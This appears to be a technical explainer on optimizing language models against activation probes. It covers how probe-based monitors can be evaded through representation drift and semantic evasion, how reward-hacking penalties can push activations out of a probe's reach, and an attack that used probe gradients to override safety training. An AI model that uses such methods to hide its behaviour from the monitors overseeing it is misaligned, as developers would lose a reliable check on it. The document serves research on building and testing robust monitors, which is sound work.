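# Optimizing a Generator Against Probes on Its Own Activations

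## How a probe reads a generator and how it can steer one

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text or image from the numbers a generative model computes internally. Researchers first used probes to study what neural networks represent, and developers now also run them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model. A probe gives each text or image a score, which a developer can also try to improve by changing the model or by intervening while it runs.

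In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google language model without alignment training, reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labeled about 23% of the replies toxic. Wehner and Fritz also trained probes to tell toxic replies from the rest using only the model's activations. If further training lowers a probe's score, the replies may become civil. But the same weights produce both the replies and the activations that the probe reads, so the score can also fall while the replies stay toxic, and the score alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

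### Activations and linear probes

The generator is a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Probes on language models usually read the residual stream, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as the representation passed between the layers of a transformer, the standard design for such models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) lists 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation for Llama 2 7B, an older open model from Meta.

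A linear probe takes an activation h, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, and adds a constant:

z = w·h + b

The logistic function turns the score z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88 and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. Training uses activations labeled ℓ = 1 for toxic and ℓ = 0 for not toxic. It keeps the generator's weights fixed and picks the w and b that minimize the average of −ℓ log p − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p). This loss grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. Its gradient with respect to w is (p − ℓ)h, so gradient descent moves w toward the activations of toxic examples and away from those of harmless ones, in proportion to the error |p − ℓ| on each example.

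Wehner and Fritz generated replies of up to 64 tokens and averaged the activations over each reply, which gave one vector per layer. They took the labels from the text classifier, fitted each probe to 500 examples, and kept layer 20 because the probes worked best there. A probe fitted to these labels can at best reproduce the text classifier's judgments of toxicity, including its mistakes. For a linear probe, scoring the average activation is the same as averaging the scores of the tokens, so one nasty phrase in a long polite reply barely changes the score. Kramár and colleagues built probes that take the highest-scoring position instead, for this reason.

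The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two toxic replies score 3 and 1 and two harmless ones score 2 and −1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means that harmless replies tend to score higher than toxic ones.

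AUROC does not depend on the cutoff at which the probe raises an alarm, so it can hide a failure. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports on a probe that separates problems with a derivable answer from problems without one. A positive score should mean "derivable". In ten runs that trained the language model further, average scores ranged from +2 to +13 for underivable problems and from +22 to +27 for derivable ones. The probe still ranked the problems almost correctly, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its old cutoff of zero, it would have classified the average underivable problem as derivable.

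Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes misclassified 99% of validation images when reading the input and 31% when reading the last block tested. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the pixels do, but they make that information easier for a linear rule to use. Similarly, when a probe fails to find a property, the property may still be present in a form that the probe cannot read. Alain and Bengio also blocked all gradients from the probes into the network so that the probes would not change the network they were measuring. Using a probe's score to improve a model gives up at least part of that separation.

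### Steering, losses and rewards

Steering changes activations during generation and leaves the weights alone. In its plainest form it adds a fixed vector at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets the strength and sign. The remaining layers work from h′, which changes the probabilities of the next token. Raj computes v by running the model on pairs of answers, one that shows a behavior and one that does not, and averaging the differences between their activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, one of which uses a linear probe's weight vector w as v. Adding αv changes that probe's score z by α(w·v), so a step of size α against w lowers the score by α times the length of w, whatever the text. A lower score at the steered layer is therefore no evidence that the steering succeeded, so one has to check what the model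 writes.

Steering often makes a generator's text worse. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives the common explanation that strong steering, or steering that accumulates over many tokens, moves activations away from those the model naturally produces, making the text less fluent and more repetitive. When Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Gemma 2, stronger steering generally increased both the intended effects and the side effects. None of the activation steering methods they tested achieved a stronger effect than well-written prompts without also causing more side effects overall.

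Raj measured how often steering works without lowering benchmark performance too much. For four models and seven behaviors, he selected the most effective steering strength whose estimated loss stayed within a set tolerance on each of three benchmarks, then tested it on fresh data. At a tolerance of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings he selected still had a reliable effect and an acceptable loss in that test. At three points, the share was 72.7%. Even settings that passed could damage abilities outside the three benchmarks. Steering less often can limit the harm. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) steers only when the activation's projection onto the unwanted direction passes a threshold, a method known as activation capping.

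Instead of intervening at every step, a developer can train the weights. Wehner and Fritz add the probe's toxicity probability to the ordinary language-modeling loss:

total loss = language-modeling loss + λp

The constant λ sets how much the probe counts toward the loss. The score is attached, meaning that backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the loss, runs through the probe into the generator. Training leaves the probe's w and b fixed and updates the generator using exact information about which changes to its activations would lower p.

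Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, use a different cost, max(0, 1 + z) for each token, which vanishes once the score reaches −1. They combine it with a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of its starting point. For a single next-token prediction their version is

KL = Σ p₀ log(p₀/p₁)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens, p₀ is the original model's probability for a token and p₁ the trained model's. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they diverge. Libon and colleagues compute it on answers to harmless instructions, so that the model keeps its general abilities. The penalty has an important limit, however: it constrains outputs and leaves activations free. If one layer encodes toxicity differently and the later layers adjust to match, the probabilities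 can stay the same and the KL penalty stays at zero.

The remaining option is reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A probe's score can be part of the reward without any gradient passing through it, in which case it is called a detached score. Ranking outputs by their probe scores works similarly. In their other method, Wehner and Fritz sampled five replies to each comment, marked the one with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and trained the model on these pairs. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, also distinguishes attached from detached scores, and describes an attached one as giving "strong gradient signals on how to break it". He wrote that he did not know how much harder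 a probe is to break without those gradients.

### Two terms in the gradient

A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Write τ for a sampled output, π(τ) for its probability, z for its score and ρ(z) for the cost of that score, which could simply be the toxicity probability. Training tries to lower the expected cost, the sum over all outputs of π(τ)ρ(z). The model's weights can influence both factors: how likely each output is, and which activations, and so which score, it produces. The product rule therefore gives two sums, one with ∇π(τ) and one with ∇z, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Since ∇π(τ) equals π(τ)∇log π(τ), both sums become averages over sampled outputs:

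∇E[ρ(z)] = E[ρ(z)∇log π(τ)] + E[ρ′(z)∇z]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the two-term gradient for any cost in which the parameters affect both the sampling and the cost itself. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to probes. The first term changes which outputs the model produces, and the second changes the score of a given output.

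If a generator gives a rude reply 40% of the time and a civil one 60% of the time, and a probe assigns them toxicity probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. Training could reduce the rude reply's frequency to 10%, which lowers the loss to 0.17. It could also leave the frequency at 40% and shift the rude reply's activations until the probe gives it 0.275. This also lowers the loss to 0.17, so a chart of the training loss would not show which change had happened.

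The second term appears only when the score is attached and the current generator is the reader, the model whose activations the probe scores. Detaching the score removes the second term and leaves the first. Using a frozen copy of the original generator as the reader has the same effect, because the score of a given text then doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so ∇z is zero.

Many attached methods use only the second term. Wehner and Fritz add the probe's probability to a loss on a fixed set of texts, so the model's sampling isn't involved. Libon and colleagues sample new texts from the current model, and Fel and colleagues class this method as keeping both terms. But the loss as Libon and colleagues write it passes gradients only through the scores of those texts, which gives only the second term unless one adds a separate term for the sampling.

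The two terms describe what each update directly lowers, but updates also have other effects. A weight change that moves activations at layer 20 also alters what the later layers receive, so it may well change the replies. This is how an attached loss can improve behavior at all. Similarly, an update that makes civil replies more likely also shifts activations. Detaching the score does not keep the probe's inputs fixed, as Fel and colleagues point out, because the current model's activations still change from one update to the next. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that activations shifted to where a probe could no longer detect them under an ordinary reward penalty.

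### A fixed probe is not a frozen reader

The literature uses "frozen" for two arrangements, and results for one need not hold for the other. A fixed probe has weights w and b that stay constant during training, but the activations it reads may change. A frozen reader also keeps the activations for any given text constant.

In a toy model, each activation has two numbers, and a probe computes its score by subtracting 1 from the first. For the sentence "Only a fool would write this", the original model produces the activation (3, 0), so the score is 2. After training, the current model produces (0, 3) for the same sentence.

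| Arrangement | Activation that the probe reads | Probe | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe, current model as reader | (0, 3) | first number − 1 | −1 |
| Fixed probe, frozen copy as reader | (3, 0) | first number − 1 | 2 |
| Updated probe, current model as reader | (0, 3) | second number − 1 | 2 |

The sentence is as insulting as before in all three rows, but the probe in the first row misses it. The "frozen" probes of Libon and colleagues and the "frozen probe" of *Honesty Is a Race* belong in that row. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses the second arrangement. During training, its reward probes run only on the base model's activations, never on those of the model being trained. This requires an extra pass of every text through the frozen copy. In the third row, the probe has been refitted during training on labeled texts rerun through the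 current model. This works as long as the refitting keeps up with changes in the activations and the property stays readable. If the score is attached, the next update will push against the new w.

### Telling the outcomes apart

A falling score can mean that the replies are less toxic. It can also mean semantic evasion, in which the unwanted behavior continues in a form that the original probe scores too low. For example, a model might switch from swear words to polite contempt if the probe had always scored polite contempt as harmless. A third possibility is representation evasion, in which the same insult now produces activations that the probe scores lower. This is related to adversarial examples for image classifiers. A single training run can produce all three. A frozen reader rules out representation evasion as a way to lower the training score, but it does not prevent semantic evasion,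 because training makes any low-scoring text more likely, including text that the probe has scored wrongly from the start.

The basic test is to run the same text through the original model and the trained one and compare the probe's scores. Since the text is identical, any difference must come from the activations. Wong and colleagues call the trained model's score minus the original's representation drift. Together with the scores of the replies from before training, it splits the total change exactly in two:

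total change = (new replies read by the trained model − new replies read by the original) + (new replies read by the original − old replies read by the original)

Suppose the average score falls from 1.0 to −2.0, and the new replies score −0.5 when run through the original model. The change in the text then accounts for 1.5 points of the fall, and drift accounts for the other 1.5.

That second half still mixes better content with semantic evasion, and separating them requires judging the replies without the probe. People or a text classifier can do this, ideally a classifier that wasn't used to label the probe's training data. Wehner and Fritz used the same classifier to label the data and judge the replies, which is convenient, but any kind of toxicity it overlooks would count as an improvement.

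Almost any fine-tuning makes activations drift, so the fair comparison is with a model trained in the same way but without the probe. A shift that lowers all scores equally leaves the ranking intact, and a new cutoff would repair the monitor. For this reason, Fel and colleagues pass a fixed set of labeled texts through each stage of the trained model and compute the original probe's AUROC there. They then train a new probe, called the refitted probe, on the finished model's activations. If the refitted probe succeeds where the original fails, the model still encodes the property, but the original probe no longer detects it.

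## Why a probe's score can change while the content does not

Neuroscientists met this problem in brain recordings. They train linear classifiers on signals from scalp electrodes to tell, for example, whether a person is imagining moving the left hand or the right. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that an electrode can have a large weight without picking up the relevant activity. They warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

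In the simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier has weights 1 and −1. The second channel gets as much weight as the first although it contains no signal. In another example, two classes differ by 3 on channel 1 and not at all on channel 2, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 alone has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier combines them to reach a correlation of 0.92, and it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

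Haufe and colleagues call such a classifier a backward model, because it works back from the measurements to the signal. A forward model describes how the measurements change when the signal changes. With two classes, that change is the difference between the class means, which is (3, 0) in the example above. For a probe fitted by least squares, Fel and colleagues write the relation between the two as

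w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

where w is the probe's weight vector, d is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activation's coordinates vary and how they vary together. Here w is the detection direction and d the content direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot and stretches those in which they hardly vary, so the probe leans toward quiet directions where little else interferes with its reading. Fel and colleagues give equal noise in all directions as the condition for w and d to coincide. Strictly, it is enough that d is one of the principal axes of Σ.

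In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the difference of means with the weights of a linear classifier as estimates of a feature's direction in image classifiers. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and brightened X-rays of hands, so they had each image with and without the feature and could compute the true direction of change. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means aligned better with the true direction than the linear classifier's weights did. The weights were still better at separating the two sets of images.

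### A worked example

Consider an activation of only two numbers, constructed for illustration:

h = (c + 3e, e)

Here c is the content, +1 for a toxic reply and −1 for a civil one, and e is noise unrelated to toxicity. On the activation (c + 3e, e), a probe with w = (1, −3) and no constant computes (c + 3e) − 3e = c. It recovers the content exactly, whatever the noise, so its AUROC is 1.0. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate to choose the next word.

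Now take a toxic reply with a score of +1 and lower the score to −1 with the smallest possible change to the activation. The gradient of the score with respect to h is w, so the smallest change lies along −w. Since w·w = 10, it is

−2w/10 = (−0.2, +0.6)

The score falls by 2, with 0.2 coming from the first coordinate and 1.8 from the second. But the later layers use only the first coordinate, which has fallen by 0.2. It would have fallen by 2 if the content had changed from toxic to civil. The noise has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means is (2, 0), and subtracting it lowers both the score and the first coordinate by 2.

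If e was initially 0, the gradient step moves the activation from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). A civil reply with noise of 0.6 would have produced the same activation, so if noise of that size is common, a check for unusual activations would not flag it. The probe's rule is correct for every activation the original model produces, and it fails here only because something other than the content has moved the activation.

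The same calculation applies to any linear probe with weights w. If the later layers use a weighted sum u·h, then lowering the probe's score by k along the gradient lowers that sum by k(u·w)/(w·w). When u and w have the same length, (u·w)/(w·w) is the cosine of the angle between them. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, its magnitude is typically around 1/64. The cosine is presumably larger in practice, because the probe and the later layers both depend on the same property, but it can't be calculated from the probe's accuracy.

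Steering against w takes this step directly. An attached loss starts from the same gradient but acts through the weights of the earlier layers, so the outcome depends on which weights training can change. Suppose training could change only c and e, the quantities that the earlier layers compute before mixing them. The score depends on c alone, so training would lower c and the reply would become civil. If training can also add a constant to the activation at the probed layer, it can take the small step of (−0.2, +0.6) instead. A real network has weights of both kinds, so an attached loss may well improve the content even when w and d are far apart.

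### Whether later layers use what the probe reads

The example assumes that the later layers use the first coordinate. In a real model, a successful probe does not show which directions affect the output, or whether the model uses the property at all. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, considers this a main limitation of the method, because a probe shows only a correlation between activations and a property. The review describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations.

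Changing the activations is a more direct test, and the results that Belinkov collects are mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's activations using the gradient of a probe that detects whether a subject is singular or plural. This made little difference to the model's predictions in general, but improved them on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting each direction they found. Some properties that probes detected accurately mattered little for the model's predictions. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they tested different properties with different interventions. Following a probe's gradient can change something the model uses, but high probe accuracy does not guarantee this.

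Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the two directions in the same language models. They fitted probes to true and false statements about cities, then asked Llama 2 models to judge statements about the meaning of Spanish words, such as the false claim that "fruta" means "goat". While the model read each statement, they shifted its activations along a probe's direction. They chose the size of the shift so that the probe would score the average false statement the same as the average true one. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means the shift did not change the model's answers and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did real truths, or the reverse.

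| Model | Direction | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | logistic-regression weights | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 70B | logistic-regression weights | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 70B | difference of means | 0.58 | 0.89 |

Both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the same change in score had far more effect along the difference of means than along w. Part of this gap comes from the size of the shift. The step along w is the shortest that produces a given change in score, so a step along the difference of means has to be longer unless the two directions coincide. Most of the gap disappears in the 70B model. The effect of the choice of direction evidently depends on the model, and Marks and Tegmark do not explain why.

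They also found that a direction can steer a model well but detect truth poorly. A difference of means computed from likely and unlikely text, without any truth labels, was a poor detector of truth but shifted the 13B model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54. The opposite can happen with a probe of arithmetic correctness, which can identify right answers but fail to steer a model toward them.

The choice of direction can matter as much in training. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers on top of a fixed image model to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs the background always matched the bird, so a classifier could succeed by using the background alone. They penalized each classifier for depending on the background along a chosen direction, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With the direction that best predicted the background,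 accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. With the difference of means, it was above 94% for both. Their explanation is that the best detector lies along coordinates that vary little, so a classifier penalized there can still use the coordinates along which the background varies most.

### How many tiny changes add up

Image classifiers have a related weakness. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that networks misclassify some images that look just like ordinary ones. This puzzled them because the networks otherwise generalized well. They suggested that such images might be extremely rare, so that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every ordinary image.

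Adversarial examples are inputs with a small change chosen to mislead a network as much as possible, and the network may misclassify them with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that they arise mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions. Researchers had previously attributed them to overfitting or nonlinearity. A linear probe on an activation with many dimensions shows why linearity would matter.

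Suppose that the activation has 4,096 coordinates and that the probe's weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. Shift every coordinate by only 0.01, downward where its weight is positive and upward where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.001 on average, and together they lower it by

4,096 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 4.1

A reply that scored 2 now scores −2.1, and its toxicity probability falls from 0.88 to 0.11. If coordinates are typically around 1 in size, none has changed by more than about 1% of that size.

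Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel. If all the weights are exactly 0.1 in size and each shift goes up or down at random, the score typically changes by about 0.064, which is 64 times less than when all the shifts push the score the same way. A probe can therefore do well on a test set and still be easy to mislead, because ordinary variation between texts rarely lines up with thousands of weights at once, while a shift that follows the gradient always does.

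A small shift in activations can still change the output. The later layers, like the probe, add up thousands of small contributions, so if their weights resemble the probe's, the reply will change along with the score. An activation is adversarial here when the score changes a lot but the quantities that the later layers use hardly change. Fel and colleagues note that researchers who deliberately searched for activations that fool probes have found them.

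### Goodhart's law for a learned score

Fel and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A probe relies on such a regularity: in the data that researchers fitted it to, low scores go with civil replies. Write the score as

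z = c + r

where c is the content and r is the probe's error. On ordinary replies r may be small. Optimization lowers z, though, and a fall in r counts for just as much as a fall in c.

How much of the fall in score comes from content and how much from error depends on the method. Suppose a developer leaves the model unchanged and picks the lowest-scoring replies. If the content c and the error r are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25, then replies that score 2 below the mean have content that is, on average, 1.6 below its mean. The other fifth of the apparent gain is error, and a more accurate probe would reduce that share. If the developer instead moves the activations directly, the split depends on how small a change produces an error, not on how often the error occurs naturally. In the worked example, the probe makes no errors on natural activations, so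 selecting by score would work perfectly, but the gradient step delivers only a tenth of the intended change.

Training on a detached score resembles selection at first, since it makes some sampled replies more likely and others less likely. After many updates, once few toxic replies remain, the content varies less between replies, but the probe's errors may vary as much as before. If the variance of the content c has fallen to 0.05 and that of the error r is still 0.25, only a sixth of any further fall in the score comes from content. Even a good probe can therefore become a poor training signal late in a run, without any change in how the model represents toxicity.

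### When the gradient follows the content

Redundancy can make a change in the probe's score carry over to what the later layers use, provided the probe reads all the copies. Suppose ten coordinates each contain c plus independent noise of the same strength. The best linear probe averages them, with a weight of 0.1 on each. Lowering its score by 2 along the gradient lowers all ten coordinates by 2, so the later layers receive the full change whichever coordinates they use. If the probe reads only one coordinate and the later layers average all ten, lowering the score by 2 lowers that average by only 0.2. Fitting methods that favor a few large weights are more likely to produce a probe that misses most of the copies.

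Another approach is to make the probe robust. A shift of length s in the activations can change a linear probe's score by at most s times the length of its weight vector w, so a probe is harder to fool when w is short relative to the gap between its average scores for the two classes. Adding random noise to the activations during fitting favors such weights. Fel and colleagues cite the standard result that, for least squares, this noise is equivalent to a penalty on the squared length of w. In the worked example, if e is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, adding noise to both coordinates while fitting the probe gives the following results, with each probe rescaled so that the two classes still score +1 and −1 on average.

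| Standard deviation of added noise | Probe | Errors on natural activations | Fall in the used coordinate when the score falls by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −3) | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | (1, −1.5) | 9% | 0.62 |
| 1 | (1, −0.6) | 20% | 1.47 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 25% | 2 |

As the noise grows, the probe turns toward the difference of means, and following its gradient changes more of the content. It also detects less accurately because it subtracts e less precisely. A developer who chose the most accurate of these four probes would therefore get the one whose score is easiest to change without changing the content. The trade-off is this steep because the used coordinate is so noisy in this example. With ten independent copies of c, the most accurate probe already has the right gradient.

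When an image classifier has had robust training, meaning it has learned from adversarially altered images, changing a picture to raise the probability of a class adds features that people recognize. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) builds on this finding. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure makes meaningless changes that are hard to see, so using one to guide an image generator can resemble an attack on the classifier. The paper also reproduces a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its training loss and accuracy stay the same, which means that good accuracy is weak evidence about the gradients.

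Averaging a loss over random noise also helps prevent tiny changes to an image from causing large changes in the loss. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, prove that if a loss never exceeds C in size, averaging it over random noise of standard deviation σ limits its slope to about 0.8C/σ, so more noise lowers this limit. They also started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 gradient steps toward a bird class with each of several classifiers. The combined steps looked like the bird when the classifier had been trained on noisy images, but not when it was an ordinary classifier.

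Unlike these networks, a linear probe has the same gradient, w, everywhere, so averaging its score over noise after fitting changes nothing. The noise has to be added while the weights are being learned, when it can help determine the components that the training data leave undetermined. There are often many of these. With 500 training examples and 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,596 independent directions have no effect on any training score. If the weights start at random values, ordinary gradient descent leaves their components along those directions unchanged, and an optimizer can exploit them to lower the score. If the weights start at zero, these components stay at zero, so movement along those directions does not affect the probe's score, even if it changes the content.

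## Steering text with a classifier's gradient during generation

A probe's gradient can change what a model writes without any training. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used the gradient of a small classifier to steer GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, toward a topic or a sentiment. The method, PPLM, doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the generated text, and setting the steering strength to zero restores the original model. The model therefore cannot learn to evade the classifier. But generating a 50-token reply takes 150 to 500 small gradient steps, which can still lead to activations that the classifier misclassifies.

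### How PPLM chooses each token

When a transformer processes a token, each layer stores two vectors for it, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and the value is the information it passes on. Together these vectors form the history, H, through which the earlier text influences the next token. PPLM changes H but not the words already written.

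For sentiment, the classifier is a linear probe on the average of the final-layer activations. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on movie reviews. It has about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 they steered. PPLM goes through the following steps for each new token:

1. The model runs forward on the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token.
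2. PPLM averages the input vectors of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities, and feeds the model this average as a stand-in for the next token. The classifier scores the resulting activation together with the earlier ones.
3. Backpropagation computes how each key and value affects the classifier's score, and PPLM changes them slightly to raise it.
4. PPLM repeats the first three steps until it has made 3 to 10 small changes.
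5. The model runs forward with the changed history, and PPLM samples the next token from the new probabilities.

The stand-in is necessary because picking a single token is a discrete choice, which gradients cannot pass through.

Write ΔH for the total change to the history and p(a) for the classifier's probability that the text has the desired attribute a. Each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + αg/‖g‖^γ, with g = ∇ log p(a)

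where the gradient is with respect to ΔH and α sets the size of the step. The exponent γ controls how much the length of the gradient matters. At γ = 0 the step is proportional to the gradient, and at γ = 1 it always has length α.

Part of this gradient passes through the stand-in for the next word, so PPLM can raise the classifier's score by making positive words more likely. But the classifier also scores the activation from which the model computes the word probabilities, and changing that activation can raise the score without making positive words more likely.

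### Two safeguards

A good steered text should satisfy the classifier and also be something that the original model could plausibly have written. Bayes' rule expresses this as

p(text | attribute) ∝ p(text) × p(attribute | text)

The classifier supplies only the last factor. Dathathri and colleagues warn that following its gradient alone quickly produces unrealistic text that fools the classifier, so they use the unmodified model in two ways to keep p(text) high.

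They add a KL penalty between the next-token probabilities before and after the change to the history, with a weight of 0.01. Then, when sampling, they blend the two sets of probabilities:

p(token) ∝ p̃^κ × p₀^(1−κ)

Here p̃ is the token's probability with the changed history, p₀ is its probability under the unmodified model, and κ is between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose steering raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5. With κ = 0.9, the token's weight is 0.5^0.9 × 0.0001^0.1, or about 0.21, before PPLM rescales the weights to sum to 1. A token with p̃ and p₀ both equal to 0.5 would have a weight of 0.5. The blend makes implausible tokens less likely without ruling them out.

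*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the original paper, describes the blend as a way of "avoiding adversarial generation". The description fits because PPLM changes the history the way an adversarial attack changes an image, by following a classifier's gradient while holding the network fixed. If this produces nonsense that the classifier rates as very positive, the unmodified model will usually give it a low probability, so the blend makes it less likely.

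However, both safeguards act only on the token probabilities. Like the KL penalty in training, they do not prevent changes that raise the classifier's score without affecting the text.

### What people and other classifiers found

Dathathri and colleagues measured success without using the steering classifier. Nine annotators compared the texts in pairs, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. A separate classifier, trained on a different set of movie reviews, labeled the texts' sentiment. The researchers tested steering with and without a selection step, which generates several texts and keeps the one the steering classifier rates highest.

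| Method | Target sentiment, according to people | Target sentiment, according to the separate classifier | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Unmodified GPT-2, with selection | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steering | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 |
| Gradient steering, with selection | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 |

Gradient steering clearly changed the content, since people saw the difference. But they judged selection alone to work about as well, and it did not make the text less fluent. Steering lowered the human fluency rating by three quarters of a point, but this damage did not show up in perplexity, an automatic measure of fluency that is lower when another language model predicts the text better. Perplexity was 42.1 for the unmodified model and 41.8 with gradient steering.

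Selection only works if the model sometimes produces what the developer wants. In a second experiment, Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 toward topics such as science or religion. They replaced the probe with a list of topic words and used the gradient of the words' total probability. People judged 11.1% of the unmodified texts to be on topic, compared with 15.8% of the texts produced with selection and 46.9% of those produced with gradient steering. Selection helped less because GPT-2 rarely wrote about the chosen topic without steering.

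The human judges were independent of the steering classifier. The separate classifier was less independent, because it had also learned sentiment from movie reviews and may make some of the same errors. Its ratings could differ sharply from people's. Dathathri and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for positive text with reinforcement learning. The separate classifier rated 77.8% of this model's texts as positive, but in direct comparisons with PPLM, people judged 13.3% of the model's texts and 84.4% of PPLM's to be positive.

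The paper also steers generation against the gradient of a toxicity probe. Steering reduced the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6% on trigger phrases that other researchers had optimized to make GPT-2 write racist text. On ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell for two of the three groups, from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

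Madotto and colleagues applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chat model trained on Reddit conversations, and scored the replies with both the steering classifier and separate classifiers. On average, the steering classifier rated 73.3% of the replies as having the desired attribute, while the separate classifiers rated only 49.5% that way. Steering may not have caused this gap. For each reply, the researchers sampled ten candidates and kept the one that the steering classifier scored best, which favors texts that it misjudges. The separate classifiers also make mistakes. The gap was about as large, at 96.5% against 70.0%, when the researchers trained small extra layers to imitate the steered replies and used no gradient steps during generation. They had built these layers for speed, because PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token on their hardware and the extra layers took 0.12. Human judges still found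 that PPLM's replies matched the desired attribute more often than the unmodified model's replies did.

### K-Steering: following a nonlinear probe

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, follow the gradient of a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Their method, K-Steering, grew out of an attack. Kirch and colleagues had used the gradients of nonlinear probes to shift a model's activations so that it would ignore its safety training. Oozeer and colleagues extended this to steer toward several attributes at once. A single classifier gives each attribute a score, and the update is

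a′ = a − α∇L(a)

where a is the activation and L(a) is the average score of the unwanted attributes minus the average score of the wanted ones. Unlike a linear probe's gradient, this one depends on the activation, so different texts move in different directions. The method can also take several steps, recomputing the gradient and shrinking the step size each time.

Unlike PPLM, K-Steering directly edits the activation that its classifier reads, so the classifier's score can improve even if the edit does not affect the later layers or change the text. The classifier is trained only on the last position of each text, but the method steers at every position, including ones unlike any in the training data.

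Oozeer and colleagues tested Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMo 2, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 1,184 questions that can be answered in six tones, such as casual or expert, and 978 debate questions that can be argued in ten styles. The main baseline, contrastive activation addition, adds a fixed difference-of-means vector. For both methods, they searched for the largest steering strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text as coherent.

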